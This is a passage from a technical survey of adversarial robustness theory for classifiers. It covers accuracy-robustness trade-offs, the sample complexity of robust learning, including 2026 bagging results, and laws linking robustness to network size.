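Zhang and colleagues divide robust error into two parts:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the probability that the classifier labels an input correctly but an allowed change could move it to or across the decision boundary. It equals the boundary volume minus the share of inputs that are near the boundary and already misclassified. Ordinary error and boundary error can both be zero, so dividing robust error into these two parts does not by itself imply a conflict. They conflict when inputs with different labels lie close together. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between strips of width ε. A classifier that matches every strip has no ordinary error but 100% robust error, while one that always answers "positive" has 50% of each.

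Their training method, TRADES, minimises an approximation of this sum. For a network f, it minimises the average of

loss(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × the largest loss(f(x), f(z)) for any z in U(x).

The first term penalises wrong answers, and the second penalises answers that change when the input changes slightly, whether or not they are right. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between them. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7%. Raising it to 5 lowered ordinary accuracy by another 5.3 points but raised robust accuracy by only 6 points. On handwritten digits, raising the weight over the same range lowered ordinary accuracy by a quarter of a point.

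### How far apart the classes are in real images

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether image classes touch, as the alternating strips do. For every training image, they found the closest training image of a different class, measuring distance by the largest difference in any pixel.

| Image set | Usual attack limit | Smallest distance between classes |
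|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two rows leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In every row, the distance is more than twice the attack limit, so the perturbation sets of differently labelled images do not overlap.

If whole classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class closest to the input is both perfectly accurate and robust to changes of size less than r, because a changed input stays within r of its own class and more than r from the others, as in the construction by Pal and colleagues. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic. They argue that the classes overlap in Tsipras and colleagues' model with one reliable feature, but not in real images.

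This reply is weaker than it looks, because samples from that model would pass the same test. Among 50,000 draws with 10,000 weak features, the closest two would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, over 60 times the attack limit of 0.06. Two draws with so many independent noisy features are almost never close in all of them, even though the distributions overlap enough to rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion assumes the samples represent the full distribution. Their result does show that the images in these benchmarks do not themselves force a trade-off.

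### Why training still loses accuracy

Poor generalization explains much of the gap between what is possible on these benchmarks and what training achieves. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the main comparison by Yang and colleagues, trained with TRADES, resisted attacks on 91% of its training images but only 49% of test images. Its ordinary accuracy was 99% on training images and 84% on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised robust test accuracy to 52% and left ordinary accuracy about the same. On images of house numbers, dropout raised a TRADES network's robust accuracy from 54% to 62% and its ordinary accuracy from 92% to 94%. An undefended network reached 97% ordinary accuracy. Dropout changes neither the data nor the set of possible classifiers, so the training method caused at least this part of the shortfall.

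Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy on handwritten digits when there were few training images, because the attacked images served as extra examples, but reduced it when there were more. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses unlabelled images. An ordinary network labels them, and the robust network learns to reproduce those labels on both the original and attacked versions. The robust network can then learn from the ordinary network's accurate predictions on many more inputs.

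Accuracy and robustness can also conflict because the family of classifiers is restricted. Morris and colleagues describe a task, due to Nakkiran, on which no linear classifier is both accurate and robust. Nakkiran attributed the conflict to the simplicity of the classifiers. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) likewise attributes the trade-off seen in practice to limited model capacity. The CIFAR-10 network that resisted attacks on 91% of its training images evidently had enough capacity to fit them, though a classifier robust on new images may need more. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes lower accuracy on unaltered inputs as a common consequence of making a model robust.

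### When one kind of robustness costs another

Robustness to one perturbation set can also reduce robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved this for the task with one reliable feature. They compared an attacker who can change every feature by 2η with one whose changes can total at most 2 (an ℓ1 limit). The second attacker can turn the reliable feature from 1 to −1 but can barely affect the sum of 10,000 weak features.

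Suppose the first attacker reverses the weak features of a positive example, and the second reverses the reliable feature of a negative one. In both cases, the reliable feature is now +1 95% of the time and the weak features are typical of a negative. The two distributions are identical, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The average of the two robust errors is therefore at least 50% for every classifier, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

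Trained networks show a milder conflict. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained one network to 71% robust accuracy against small changes to every pixel and another to 66% against changes whose total size across all pixels is limited. A network trained on both attacks resisted both on 61% of images. Another network reached 66% when the attacker could choose between changing pixels and slightly rotating or shifting the image, but 56% when the attacker could mix the two.

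Recent systems still have this problem. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, and found that their worst robust accuracy across several distance measures averaged 23.5 points below their robust accuracy under the usual per-pixel limit. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised networks and resists attacks under three distance measures at once on 18% of images in CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, compared with 16% for the better of two earlier methods. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports that training against small pixel changes also helps against most attacks that alter an image's visible content, but training on most of those attacks tends to weaken resistance to small pixel changes.

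### Ignoring changes that matter

A model can also be too robust. If an allowed change turns a 3 into a 5, a model that still answers "3" is wrong, but it is right under the corrupted-instance definition. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) produced such changes in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They found a similar digit of another class, aligned it with the original and moved the original's pixels toward it. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results.

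One tested model was certified to have at least 87% robust accuracy for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 100 digits altered automatically within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On hand-edited digits, it agreed with people on 12%. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed the original label on images that people now read as different digits. On the images whose label had changed, an undefended network agreed with people more often than any of the robust models did.

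These results also show that separation between classes in a data set does not guarantee that small perturbations preserve the label. Training digits of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, so their perturbation sets do not overlap at a limit of 0.3. But hand edits within that limit changed the label people gave to 26% of digits. The data set contains no images like the edited ones, so a model can score well by relying on a feature that predicts the label there but does not define it, such as the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8.

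Choosing a smaller limit reduces the problem but does not remove it. Even if the limit is too small for any change within it to alter an image's true label, a model may still fail on larger changes that people would ignore. A better distance measure would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could classify an image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

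## Does robustness need more training data?

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in the previous section resisted attacks on a much larger share of their training images than of their test images, which suggests that they had too few training examples. For some data distributions, robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning. But two papers from 2026 proved that, in the worst case over all distributions, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning if the learner may combine many classifiers by vote.

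### A task where one example is enough for accuracy

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two Gaussian classes with opposite centres. Suppose that in each of 10,000 coordinates the positive class averages either 1 or −1, the negative class averages the opposite, and the noise has a standard deviation of 6. The learner doesn't know which sign belongs to which coordinate.

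The simplest learner takes one training example, multiplies it by its label, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. This classifier mislabels about 0.3% of new inputs, although its weights are mostly noise. Their average absolute value is about 4.9, and the signal in each is 1. On an unaltered input, the noise in 10,000 weights largely cancels, but an attacker can exploit it in every coordinate. Changing each coordinate by 0.25 can move the score by 0.25 × 4.9 × 10,000, or about 12,000, which is more than the typical score of 10,000. Robust error is therefore around 70%. Averaging five examples reduces the noise enough to bring robust error below 1%.

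The gap widens as the number of coordinates, n, grows. Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow in proportion to the fourth root of n, which keeps the task just easy enough for one example to give an ordinary error of at most 1%. For an attacker who can change each coordinate by ε, the number of examples m needed for low robust error satisfies

c / log n ≤ m / (ε²√n) ≤ C,

where c and C are constants. The formula holds for ε up to a quarter of the typical class average. Up to the logarithm, then, a hundred times as many coordinates require ten times as many examples. If ε is below about a quarter of n to the power −1/4, one example is enough for robustness too.

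The upper limit comes from averaging examples, as above. The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm and every type of classifier. To prove it, Schmidt and colleagues draw the class centre at random and ask how precisely a learner can estimate it from m examples. With few examples and a lot of noise, the best estimate is close to zero in every coordinate. As far as the learner can tell, new positives are Gaussian draws around this estimate and new negatives are draws around its mirror image. If no coordinate of the estimate exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every positive and add it to every negative. Both classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong half the time, and the attacker doesn't need to know which one the learner chose.

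The gap disappears in a slightly different task, where every coordinate is exactly 1 or −1 and agrees with the class slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers again need on the order of √n examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to resist small changes. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to 1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it learns robustly from one example. Images of handwritten digits resemble this task because most of their pixels are almost black or almost white. Schmidt and colleagues added a similar rounding step to their networks, which then needed much less data to become robust on digits. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

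They also trained networks on random subsets of three image sets. Reaching a given accuracy under attack always took many more images than reaching the same accuracy without one. On house numbers, which have more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. These experiments measure how much data one training method needs, whereas the Gaussian theorem covers every method. The survey *It Is All About Data* describes later work on this gap, much of it also about mixtures of Gaussians.

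### Why the best robust classifier on the training data can fail

A theory that covers every data distribution has to measure the difficulty of learning by the family of classifiers instead. In the standard framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a family is learnable if some fixed number of examples is enough for the learner to come close to the error of the family's best member with high probability, whatever the distribution. Robust PAC learning replaces error with robust error.

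In ordinary PAC learning, if the family's VC dimension d is finite, choosing the member with the fewest errors on the training data works, and the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to d. The natural robust version, robust empirical risk minimization, chooses the member with the fewest robust errors on the training data. Both are proper learners, meaning that their output always belongs to the family, whereas an improper learner may output a classifier from outside it.

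Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that for some families no proper learner can succeed, even with a VC dimension of 1. Their construction can be illustrated with 3,000 positive points whose perturbation sets don't overlap. Every classifier in the family labels all inputs positive except for 1,000 single inputs, its flaws, which it labels negative. Each of its flaws lies inside the perturbation set of a different point, but not at the point itself. The family has one classifier for every choice of 1,000 points, and no two classifiers share a flaw.

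The VC dimension is 1 because no two spots can receive all four combinations of labels. If the two spots are flaws of the same classifier, every member labels them the same way. If they belong to different classifiers, no member labels both negative.

Suppose the data come from only 2,000 of the points, and the learner isn't told which. One classifier has all its flaws near the other 1,000 points, so its robust error is zero. A training set of 1,000 examples contains at most 1,000 of the points in use. The learner can easily choose a classifier with no flaws near those, but its 1,000 flaws then lie near unseen points, and at least half of the unseen points are in use. On average, at least 500 flaws are near points in use, so the average robust error is at least 25%. Ordinary error is still zero, because every classifier in the class labels the points themselves correctly.

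With enough examples, the learner would see all 2,000 points. To make the learner fail at every sample size, Montasser and colleagues combined infinitely many such constructions, one for each sample size, into a single family whose VC dimension is still 1.

A majority vote of any three members of the family removes the flaws, though the vote isn't itself a member of the family. The three have their flaws in different places, so at least two of them answer "positive" at every spot.

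Montasser and colleagues proved that a vote among classifiers can robustly learn any family with finite VC dimension d, under any perturbation set. Their learner used boosting, which trains classifiers one after another and concentrates each on the points that the earlier ones get wrong. The number of examples in their guarantee is proportional to d × d*, ignoring logarithms. The dual VC dimension d* is the size of the largest set of classifiers in the family such that, for every subset, some input is labeled positive by exactly the classifiers in that subset. For linear classifiers, d* is about as small as d. In the worst case it is 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 when d is 10. For seven years, nobody knew whether robustness could require exponentially more data.

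### The 2026 answer

It does not. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, published in August, proved that the number of examples needs to grow only in proportion to d when some member of the family has zero robust error. Hanneke and Shaeiri independently proved the same in September and extended it to the case where every member makes some robust errors. To come within α of the best member's robust error, with a probability of failure of at most δ, their learner needs on the order of

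(d + log(1/δ)) / α examples if the best member has zero robust error, and

(d + log(1/δ)) / α² examples in general.

Both bounds match those for ordinary learning up to constant factors, for every perturbation set. No better general bound is possible, because ordinary learning is the special case in which the attacker can't change anything. Montasser's version of the second bound has an extra logarithmic factor.

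Both learners use bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. It trains many classifiers on random selections of the data and lets them vote. Here, each classifier is trained by robust empirical risk minimization on its own selection. Montasser draws the selections with replacement, so an example can appear several times. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep or drop each example with equal probability, and the exact form of their method trains one voter on each possible subset of the data.

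A vote helps because the attacker must choose one changed input for all the voters. Each robustly trained classifier may err somewhere near a new input, as in the example above, but the vote fails only if at least half of them err at the same point. If we fix one changed version of each input, an error on that version is an ordinary error, and the ordinary theory limits how many voters make it. Montasser's proof builds on this observation.

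Hanneke and Shaeiri state that their main technical ideas came out of a long exchange with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5. Montasser used ChatGPT Pro and Codex in developing several of the ideas and proofs.

### Counting the failures

Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof for the case of zero robust error takes about two pages. They start with m training examples on which some member of the family makes no robust errors. They remove one example, let the classifiers trained on subsets of the rest vote, and check whether an attacker can make this vote wrong on the removed example. They repeat this for each example and let q be the number of failures. They show that q is at most 60d, however large m is.

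For every failure, we choose one changed version of the example on which the vote was wrong and call it the example's weak spot. A classifier can be wrong at this weak spot only if its training subset left the example out, because it makes no robust errors on its own training data.

The first half of the proof shows that many subsets produce classifiers with many errors. Half of all subsets of the m examples leave out a given failed example. The vote at that example's weak spot was wrong, so at least half of the classifiers from those subsets, and therefore at least a quarter of all the classifiers, are wrong there. This holds for each of the q weak spots, so the classifiers are wrong at an average of at least q/4 of them. Since no classifier can be wrong at more than q, at least 1/16 of the subsets must produce classifiers that are wrong at q/5 or more weak spots for the average to be this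 high.

The second half shows that such classifiers must be rare. Consider one particular pattern of errors, covering at least q/5 weak spots. Every subset that produces it has to leave out all the corresponding examples. A random subset leaves out a given q/5 examples with probability 2^(−q/5), so no single pattern accounts for more than this share of the subsets. The VC dimension limits the number of patterns. By a standard result called Sauer's lemma, a family of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns on q points when q is at least d, where e is about 2.718. Together, these patterns have to cover 1/16 of all subsets, so

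2^(q/5) ≤ 16 × (eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only as a power of q, so the inequality eventually fails. It fails for every d once q reaches 60d.

This count also bounds the error on new inputs. The training examples and the next input are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the one left out. The vote's expected robust error on a new input is therefore at most 60d divided by the total number of examples, including the new one. With a VC dimension d of 10 and 60,000 training examples, that is 600 in 60,001, or just under 1%. The inequality behind the round figure of 60d is a little stronger. When d is 10, it stops holding at about 350 failures, which would give 0.6%.

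These bounds hold only up to constants, which leaves a sizeable factor undetermined. For ordinary learning, a classical method guarantees an expected error of at most d/m, which is less than 0.02% with the same 60,000 examples. The true figure for robust learning could be nearer to this or to 1%, depending on constants that were not optimised in the proofs.

The bound on q limits the average robust error over random training sets. To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri run the procedure on prefixes of the data of many different lengths and take another vote among the resulting classifiers. When even the best member makes robust errors, a simple majority is too crude, so their learner averages the votes into a score and uses held-out examples to choose how high the score must be for a positive answer.

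### The price is in training runs

Voting over all subsets of 60,000 examples would take 2^60,000 training runs, but a random sample of the subsets is enough. The size of that sample depends on the dual VC dimension, d*. Montasser's learner makes on the order of d* + log(1/δ) calls to the robust trainer, which performs robust empirical risk minimization. The calls are independent, so they can run in parallel. The boosting learner of 2019 made its calls in sequence and could need on the order of m^d of them.

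Montasser also proved that for every d, there are families with VC dimension d and dual VC dimension d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that relies on the robust trainer needs at least d* calls to it. With fewer calls, the learner's robust error exceeds 20% with a probability of at least one third, no matter how many examples it has. When d is 10, the learner needs at least 2,047 calls, whereas in ordinary learning a vote among three trained classifiers is enough.

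In the hard families, for any collection of fewer than d* classifiers, there are two inputs with opposite correct labels that the collection can't distinguish. Each classifier gives both inputs the same label. The attacker can turn a new positive example into the first input or a new negative example into the second. However a learner combines the returned classifiers, it can't tell the two inputs apart, so it can do no better than guess.

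The number of calls is not typically exponential. For linear classifiers d* is close to d, and for some standard kinds of neural network it is at most a power of d. A single call may itself take a great deal of computation, but this does not increase the amount of data needed.

Some families can be learned without a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri showed that a proper learner, which outputs a classifier from the family, succeeds if, for some number k, the family always contains a classifier that agrees with the majority vote wherever fewer than 1/k of the voting classifiers differ from it. The amount of data in their guarantee grows in proportion to d × k log k. The family with private flaws has no such k, because every member has many flaws and the majority vote has none.

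### Why trained networks still seem to need more

The 2026 theorems compare the data needed with and without an attacker in the worst case, while the Gaussian result of Schmidt and colleagues makes that comparison on one easy task. Linear classifiers with 10,000 weights have a VC dimension of 10,000, so the worst-case theory requires many thousands of examples, with or without an attacker. In the Gaussian task, one example was enough for accuracy and five for robustness, both far below the worst-case requirement. That task is unusually easy without an attacker, and adding one removes part of this advantage. Robustness can therefore multiply the data needed on an easy distribution without raising the amount that suffices on every distribution.

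The first comparison is often more relevant in practice, because image sets are much easier to learn than the worst case. Large networks can fit the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 even with random labels, which implies a VC dimension of roughly 50,000 or more. The bound of 60d/m is then at least 60, which guarantees nothing because no error can exceed 1. The theorems do not show whether 50,000 images are enough to train a robust network.

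They may still explain part of the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images. In the experiments of Schmidt and colleagues, adversarial training fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly under attack but reached a robust accuracy of only 47% on test images. Longer training can reduce robust performance on new data even as the robust loss on the training data keeps falling. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this effect, called robust overfitting, in 2020. Adversarial training outputs a single network, so it is a proper learner of the kind that can fit all its training data robustly and still fail on new data.

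This explanation is only a conjecture for real networks. The families on which proper learners fail are artificial, and no one has shown that the errors of adversarially trained networks are particular to each network. If they are, separately trained networks should fail at different points near the same image, and a vote among them should be noticeably more robust than any single network. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is evidence against this, since it shows that networks trained on different data share many of their errors. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether votes among adversarially trained networks would reduce robust overfitting.

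### When the changed input has its own correct label

All the positive results above use the corrupted-instance definition, under which a changed input keeps the label of the original. The error-region definition, which uses the changed input's own label, leads to the opposite conclusion. Under that definition, the theorem of Gourdeau and colleagues from the first section shows that only families of at most two classifiers that disagree on every input can be robustly learned on every distribution.

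The difference arises because a labelled example gives the learner the right answer for its entire perturbation set under the corrupted-instance definition, but for only one point under the error-region definition. Under the error-region definition, the attacker can also move inputs to places where no training example falls.

Assumptions about the data distribution make robust learning easier, but only to a limited extent. Gourdeau and colleagues studied rules that answer "yes" when certain bits are all 1, with inputs drawn uniformly at random from strings of n bits. These rules are robustly learnable if the attacker can flip a number of bits proportional to log n. If the number of flips grows faster than log n, no learner can learn them robustly from a number of examples polynomial in n.

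Suppose an attacker can flip 20 bits of a string, and the true rule is one of two candidates. Each candidate says "yes" only when a particular set of 40 bits are all 1, and the two sets don't overlap. A random string satisfies a given rule with a probability of about one in a trillion, so a million training examples will almost certainly all be labelled "no" and won't help the learner tell which rule is true. But in a typical string, about 20 of a rule's 40 bits are already 1. For 81% of strings, the attacker can therefore satisfy one rule but not the other with at most 20 flips. Any answer the learner gives on the altered string is wrong under one of the rules, so its robust error, averaged over the two, is at least 40%. Its ordinary error can still be practically zero if it always answers "no".

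For long strings, this attacker needs far fewer flips than the roughly √n that the geometry of the cube requires. The weakness here comes from missing information. If the learner can request the correct labels of strings it chooses, it can identify the rule exactly and make no errors.

### What a particular perturbation set requires

The 2026 bounds hold for every perturbation set at once, but some perturbation sets make learning much easier. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, give an extreme example in which the family contains every possible classifier, so its VC dimension is infinite, and the attacker can turn any input into any other. A classifier without robust errors must then give the same answer everywhere, and one example is enough to determine which. In a milder case, the attacker can corrupt all but k features of an input. A linear classifier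 can rely only on those k, so it needs a number of examples proportional to k, even if there are infinitely many other features.

They also showed that a learner can gain from knowing the perturbation set away from its training examples. Suppose inputs come in threes: one that is always positive, one that is always negative, and a middle one that classifiers in the family may label either way. In each triple, the attacker can turn either the positive or the negative input into the middle one, but not both. A learner that knows which change is possible in each triple can label all the middle inputs correctly without any training data. A learner that knows only the allowed changes to its training examples, as in adversarial training, has to guess in the other triples. For any number of examples, some perturbation set leaves it with a robust error of at least one sixth. This doesn't conflict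 with the later theorems, because the family in this example has infinite VC dimension.

For any family and perturbation set, Montasser and colleagues defined a quantity that determines the necessary number of examples up to logarithmic factors. It comes from a graph that links two data sets if they differ in a single example and the two differing examples have opposite labels and overlapping perturbation sets. An attacker can then present an input that fits either data set, and the learner must decide which label to favour. In 2022 they conjectured that this quantity is never much larger than the VC dimension, and Montasser's bagging theorem confirmed this. The exact amount of data needed for a given perturbation set is still unknown. In the same paper, they also conjectured a formula for it in terms of a different dimension, and Hanneke and Shaeiri list this conjecture first among their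 open problems.

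## Does robustness need larger networks?

A network large enough to fit its training data may still be too small to fit them smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke proved this in 2021 for a wide range of models, in a theorem known as the universal law of robustness. It measures smoothness by the model's Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance, which is low for a smooth model. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy labels on inputs with d coordinates each, then, up to a logarithmic factor,

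Lipschitz constant ≥ constant × √(nd/p).

For n training examples in d dimensions, keeping the Lipschitz constant bounded as the data set grows takes on the order of nd parameters. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) showed in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* that fitting the noisy labels without requiring smoothness takes on the order of n parameters, so a smooth fit takes on the order of d times as many.

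### What the law assumes

The theorem covers models that output a score, with labels between −1 and 1 and independent training examples. The labels must contain noise, so that even the best prediction has a mean squared error σ² above zero. The model must fit part of that noise, meaning its mean squared error on the training data is at most σ² − γ for some positive γ. Its parameters may grow no faster than a power of n and d, and a small change in them may change the output only by a limited amount.

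The last assumption is isoperimetry, which here means that smooth functions are nearly constant on the inputs. If f has Lipschitz constant L, then

Pr [ f(x) differs from its average by t or more ] ≤ 2 exp(−dt² / (2cL²))

for a constant c, so the typical deviation is about L/√d. Gaussian inputs with a typical length of 1 have this property, as do inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1. Mixtures of such distributions are also allowed. The theorem concludes that, with high probability, every model in the class that fits the training data this well has a Lipschitz constant of at least order γ√(nd/p).

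### From one function to a whole class

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips, 1 or −1, independent of the inputs. The noise level σ² is then 1. The squared error on one example is (f(x) − y)² = 1 − 2y·f(x) + f(x)². If this error averages at most 1 − γ over the examples, the average of y·f(x) must be at least γ/2, so the function has to correlate with the coin flips.

If a function f is chosen before the data is drawn, its average value contributes almost nothing to the correlation, because the coin-flip labels average out to nearly zero. The correlation therefore comes almost entirely from f's deviation from its average, which is about L/√d on each example and has a random sign once multiplied by the label. Over n examples, these products average out to about L/√(nd). If L is small, a correlation of γ/2 is much larger than this, and its probability is at most about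 exp(−C·ndγ²/L²), where C is a constant.

A class with p parameters gives many chances for a lucky match. It contains infinitely many functions, but rounding every parameter to one of K values leaves K^p functions, and with a fine enough grid one of them is close to any given member of the class. The probability that any of them fits the noise is at most

K^p × exp(−C·ndγ²/L²).

This is tiny unless L² is at least of order ndγ²/(p log K). Taking the square root gives the law, with log K as the logarithmic factor. Without a limit on the size of the parameters, the grid would be infinite and the counting argument would not work.

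Bubeck and Sellke also showed that the formula has the right order. For any p between roughly n and n(d + 1), they constructed functions with p parameters that fit generic data with a Lipschitz constant of order √(nd/p).

### The arithmetic for handwritten digits

The standard collection of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. With that many parameters, the law permits a Lipschitz constant L of order 1. With only 60,000 parameters, L is at least of order √784 = 28. If a model's score on a training image equals the label, 1 or −1, no change to the image shorter than 1/L can reverse the score's sign. For images scaled to length 1, this guaranteed distance can be about 1 with 47 million parameters, but is at most about 0.036 with 60,000.

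The figure of 47 million parameters counts every pixel as a separate dimension. But d enters the proof only through the size of the deviations, L/√d, and pixels that are always black don't shrink them. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the inputs lie on a curved surface of lower dimension, the dimension of that surface can replace d. With 20 effective dimensions, the network would need 1.2 million parameters.

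Less label noise also lowers the number of parameters required. If 1% of labels are flipped at random, σ² is about 0.04, and γ can be at most σ². By the formula, a Lipschitz constant of order 1 then requires γ²nd parameters, which is at most about 74,000.

All these figures set the unknown constant in the law to 1. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, gives a version with explicit constants, in which the lower bound for Gaussian inputs is

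(γ/512) × √(nd/Q).

Here Q is p times a logarithm of at least 3.9, plus a small term for the probability of failure. Two inputs of length 1 at right angles are 1.41 apart, so giving them opposite labels already requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.41. For 60,000 coin-flip labels and 784 dimensions, Peter's bound exceeds 1.41 only for models with fewer than 25 parameters. The law is therefore well established as a rule for how the requirement grows, but 47 million is not a proven threshold for any real network.

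### Two-layer networks with weights of any size

Before the universal law, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured that a two-layer network with m neurons needs a Lipschitz constant of order √(n/m) to fit random labels, however large its weights are. Such a network has about md parameters, so this formula is the same as the universal law's. It implies that a smooth fit needs about one neuron per training example.

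The universal law didn't settle the conjecture, because it assumes a limit on the size of the weights. For deeper networks, the law fails without this assumption. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with enormous weights that fit noisy labels with a Lipschitz constant far below the law's threshold for their number of parameters.

In July 2026, Shmalo proved the two-layer conjecture up to a logarithmic factor in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*. The proof covers every activation function made of straight pieces, the most common of which is the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. For inputs drawn from a sphere or a Gaussian, every such network that fits the data exactly has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n / (m log(Cmnd))), where C is a constant.

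The proof counts functions instead of weights. Each ReLU neuron adds a term that is flat on one side of a hyperplane and rises at a constant slope on the other, with a kink along the hyperplane. Neurons that share a hyperplane can be merged into one, even if their weights are huge and nearly cancel. After merging, each remaining kink lies on a different hyperplane.

Near a point that lies on only one kink, all the other neurons are linear, so crossing the kink changes the slope by exactly the coefficient of its neuron. A function with Lipschitz constant L has a slope between −L and L on both sides, so the coefficient is at most 2L in absolute value. Kinks on distinct hyperplanes therefore cannot cancel. For example, two neurons with coefficients of 10,000 and −10,000 and parallel hyperplanes leave a slope of about 10,000 in the strip between them, however thin it is. Every smooth network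 can thus be rewritten with weights of limited size, and the counting argument applies again.

This reasoning fails for smooth activation functions. A network of smooth neurons can have large weights and still compute a function with a gentle slope, for example by multiplying the difference between two almost identical neurons by a huge number. For general activation functions, Shmalo proved the conjecture without a logarithm for a single neuron and, under further conditions, for a few more. The conjecture remains open for larger widths, and it is also not known whether ReLU networks need the logarithm.

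Shmalo also constructed a smooth fit with 2n neurons, two for each training example. Each pair forms a bump that is zero unless the cosine of the angle between the input and the example exceeds 0.75, and that rises to the example's label at the example itself. If the examples are nearly at right angles to one another, as random points in high dimensions are, the network's Lipschitz constant is below 5 for any n.

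Training doesn't easily find such solutions. Shmalo trained networks on 192 randomly labelled points in 24 dimensions and penalised an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The measured constant was 5.5 with 24 neurons and 4.8 with 384, a reduction of 14%, while the lower limit √(n/m) fell by 75%. Training may not have found the smoothest fit, so this experiment doesn't show how smooth a network of each width can be.

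### Other inputs, and classifiers

Wu and colleagues dropped the assumption of isoperimetry and proved a lower bound of order γ√(n/p), without the factor √d, for any distribution on a bounded region. They also proved a bound of order γn^(1/d) that holds for any number of parameters, because n points in a bounded region cannot all be far apart. This bound is very weak in high dimensions: n^(1/d) is only 1.014 when n = 60,000 and d = 784.

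Peter's own extension covers distributions whose tails fall off exponentially, more slowly than a Gaussian's. These include suitably scaled log-concave distributions, whose density has a concave logarithm, such as products of Laplace distributions. Peter proved the original bound for them when Q is at most 61n. A smooth fit of the digits with nd parameters would be well outside that range, with Q above 784n. For larger Q, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is only of order √d × n/Q, which drops to 1 when Q is about n√d, or 1.7 million for the digits if constants are ignored. Peter also constructed a case with Laplace inputs in which this weaker bound is accurate up to a constant factor once Q is a large enough multiple of n. Heavier tails can therefore allow a smooth fit with fewer parameters.

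Classifiers need a different measure of smoothness, because a label jumps at the decision boundary and multiplying the underlying score by 1,000 changes its Lipschitz constant without changing any label. von Berg and colleagues use the average distance from a random input to the nearest input the classifier labels differently. They consider a finite class of classifiers and let p be the logarithm of the number of classifiers in it, which is about 5.5 per weight for a network with 8-bit weights. If a classifier's training error is at least γ below the lowest error that any member of the class has on new data, this average distance is at most of order (1/γ)√(p/(nd)), plus a term of order 1/√d. A distance of order 1 again requires p to be of order nd. In their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the average distance increased with network width.

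If inputs come from a single isoperimetric distribution and both labels are common, extra parameters can't make the average distance to the decision boundary large. For example, if a classifier splits d-dimensional Gaussian inputs of length about 1 equally between two labels, the average distance is at most 0.8/√d, or 0.03 when d = 784, whatever the size of the network. A classifier that fits noise and still has a large average distance must give almost all inputs the same label and confine the exceptions to small regions around individual training examples.

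### Robust fitting without noise

The law covers only data whose labels contain noise. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) asked how many parameters a ReLU network needs to correctly label every point within some distance of each example in any data set of n training examples. The answer depends on the ratio ρ of that distance to half the smallest gap between differently labelled examples.

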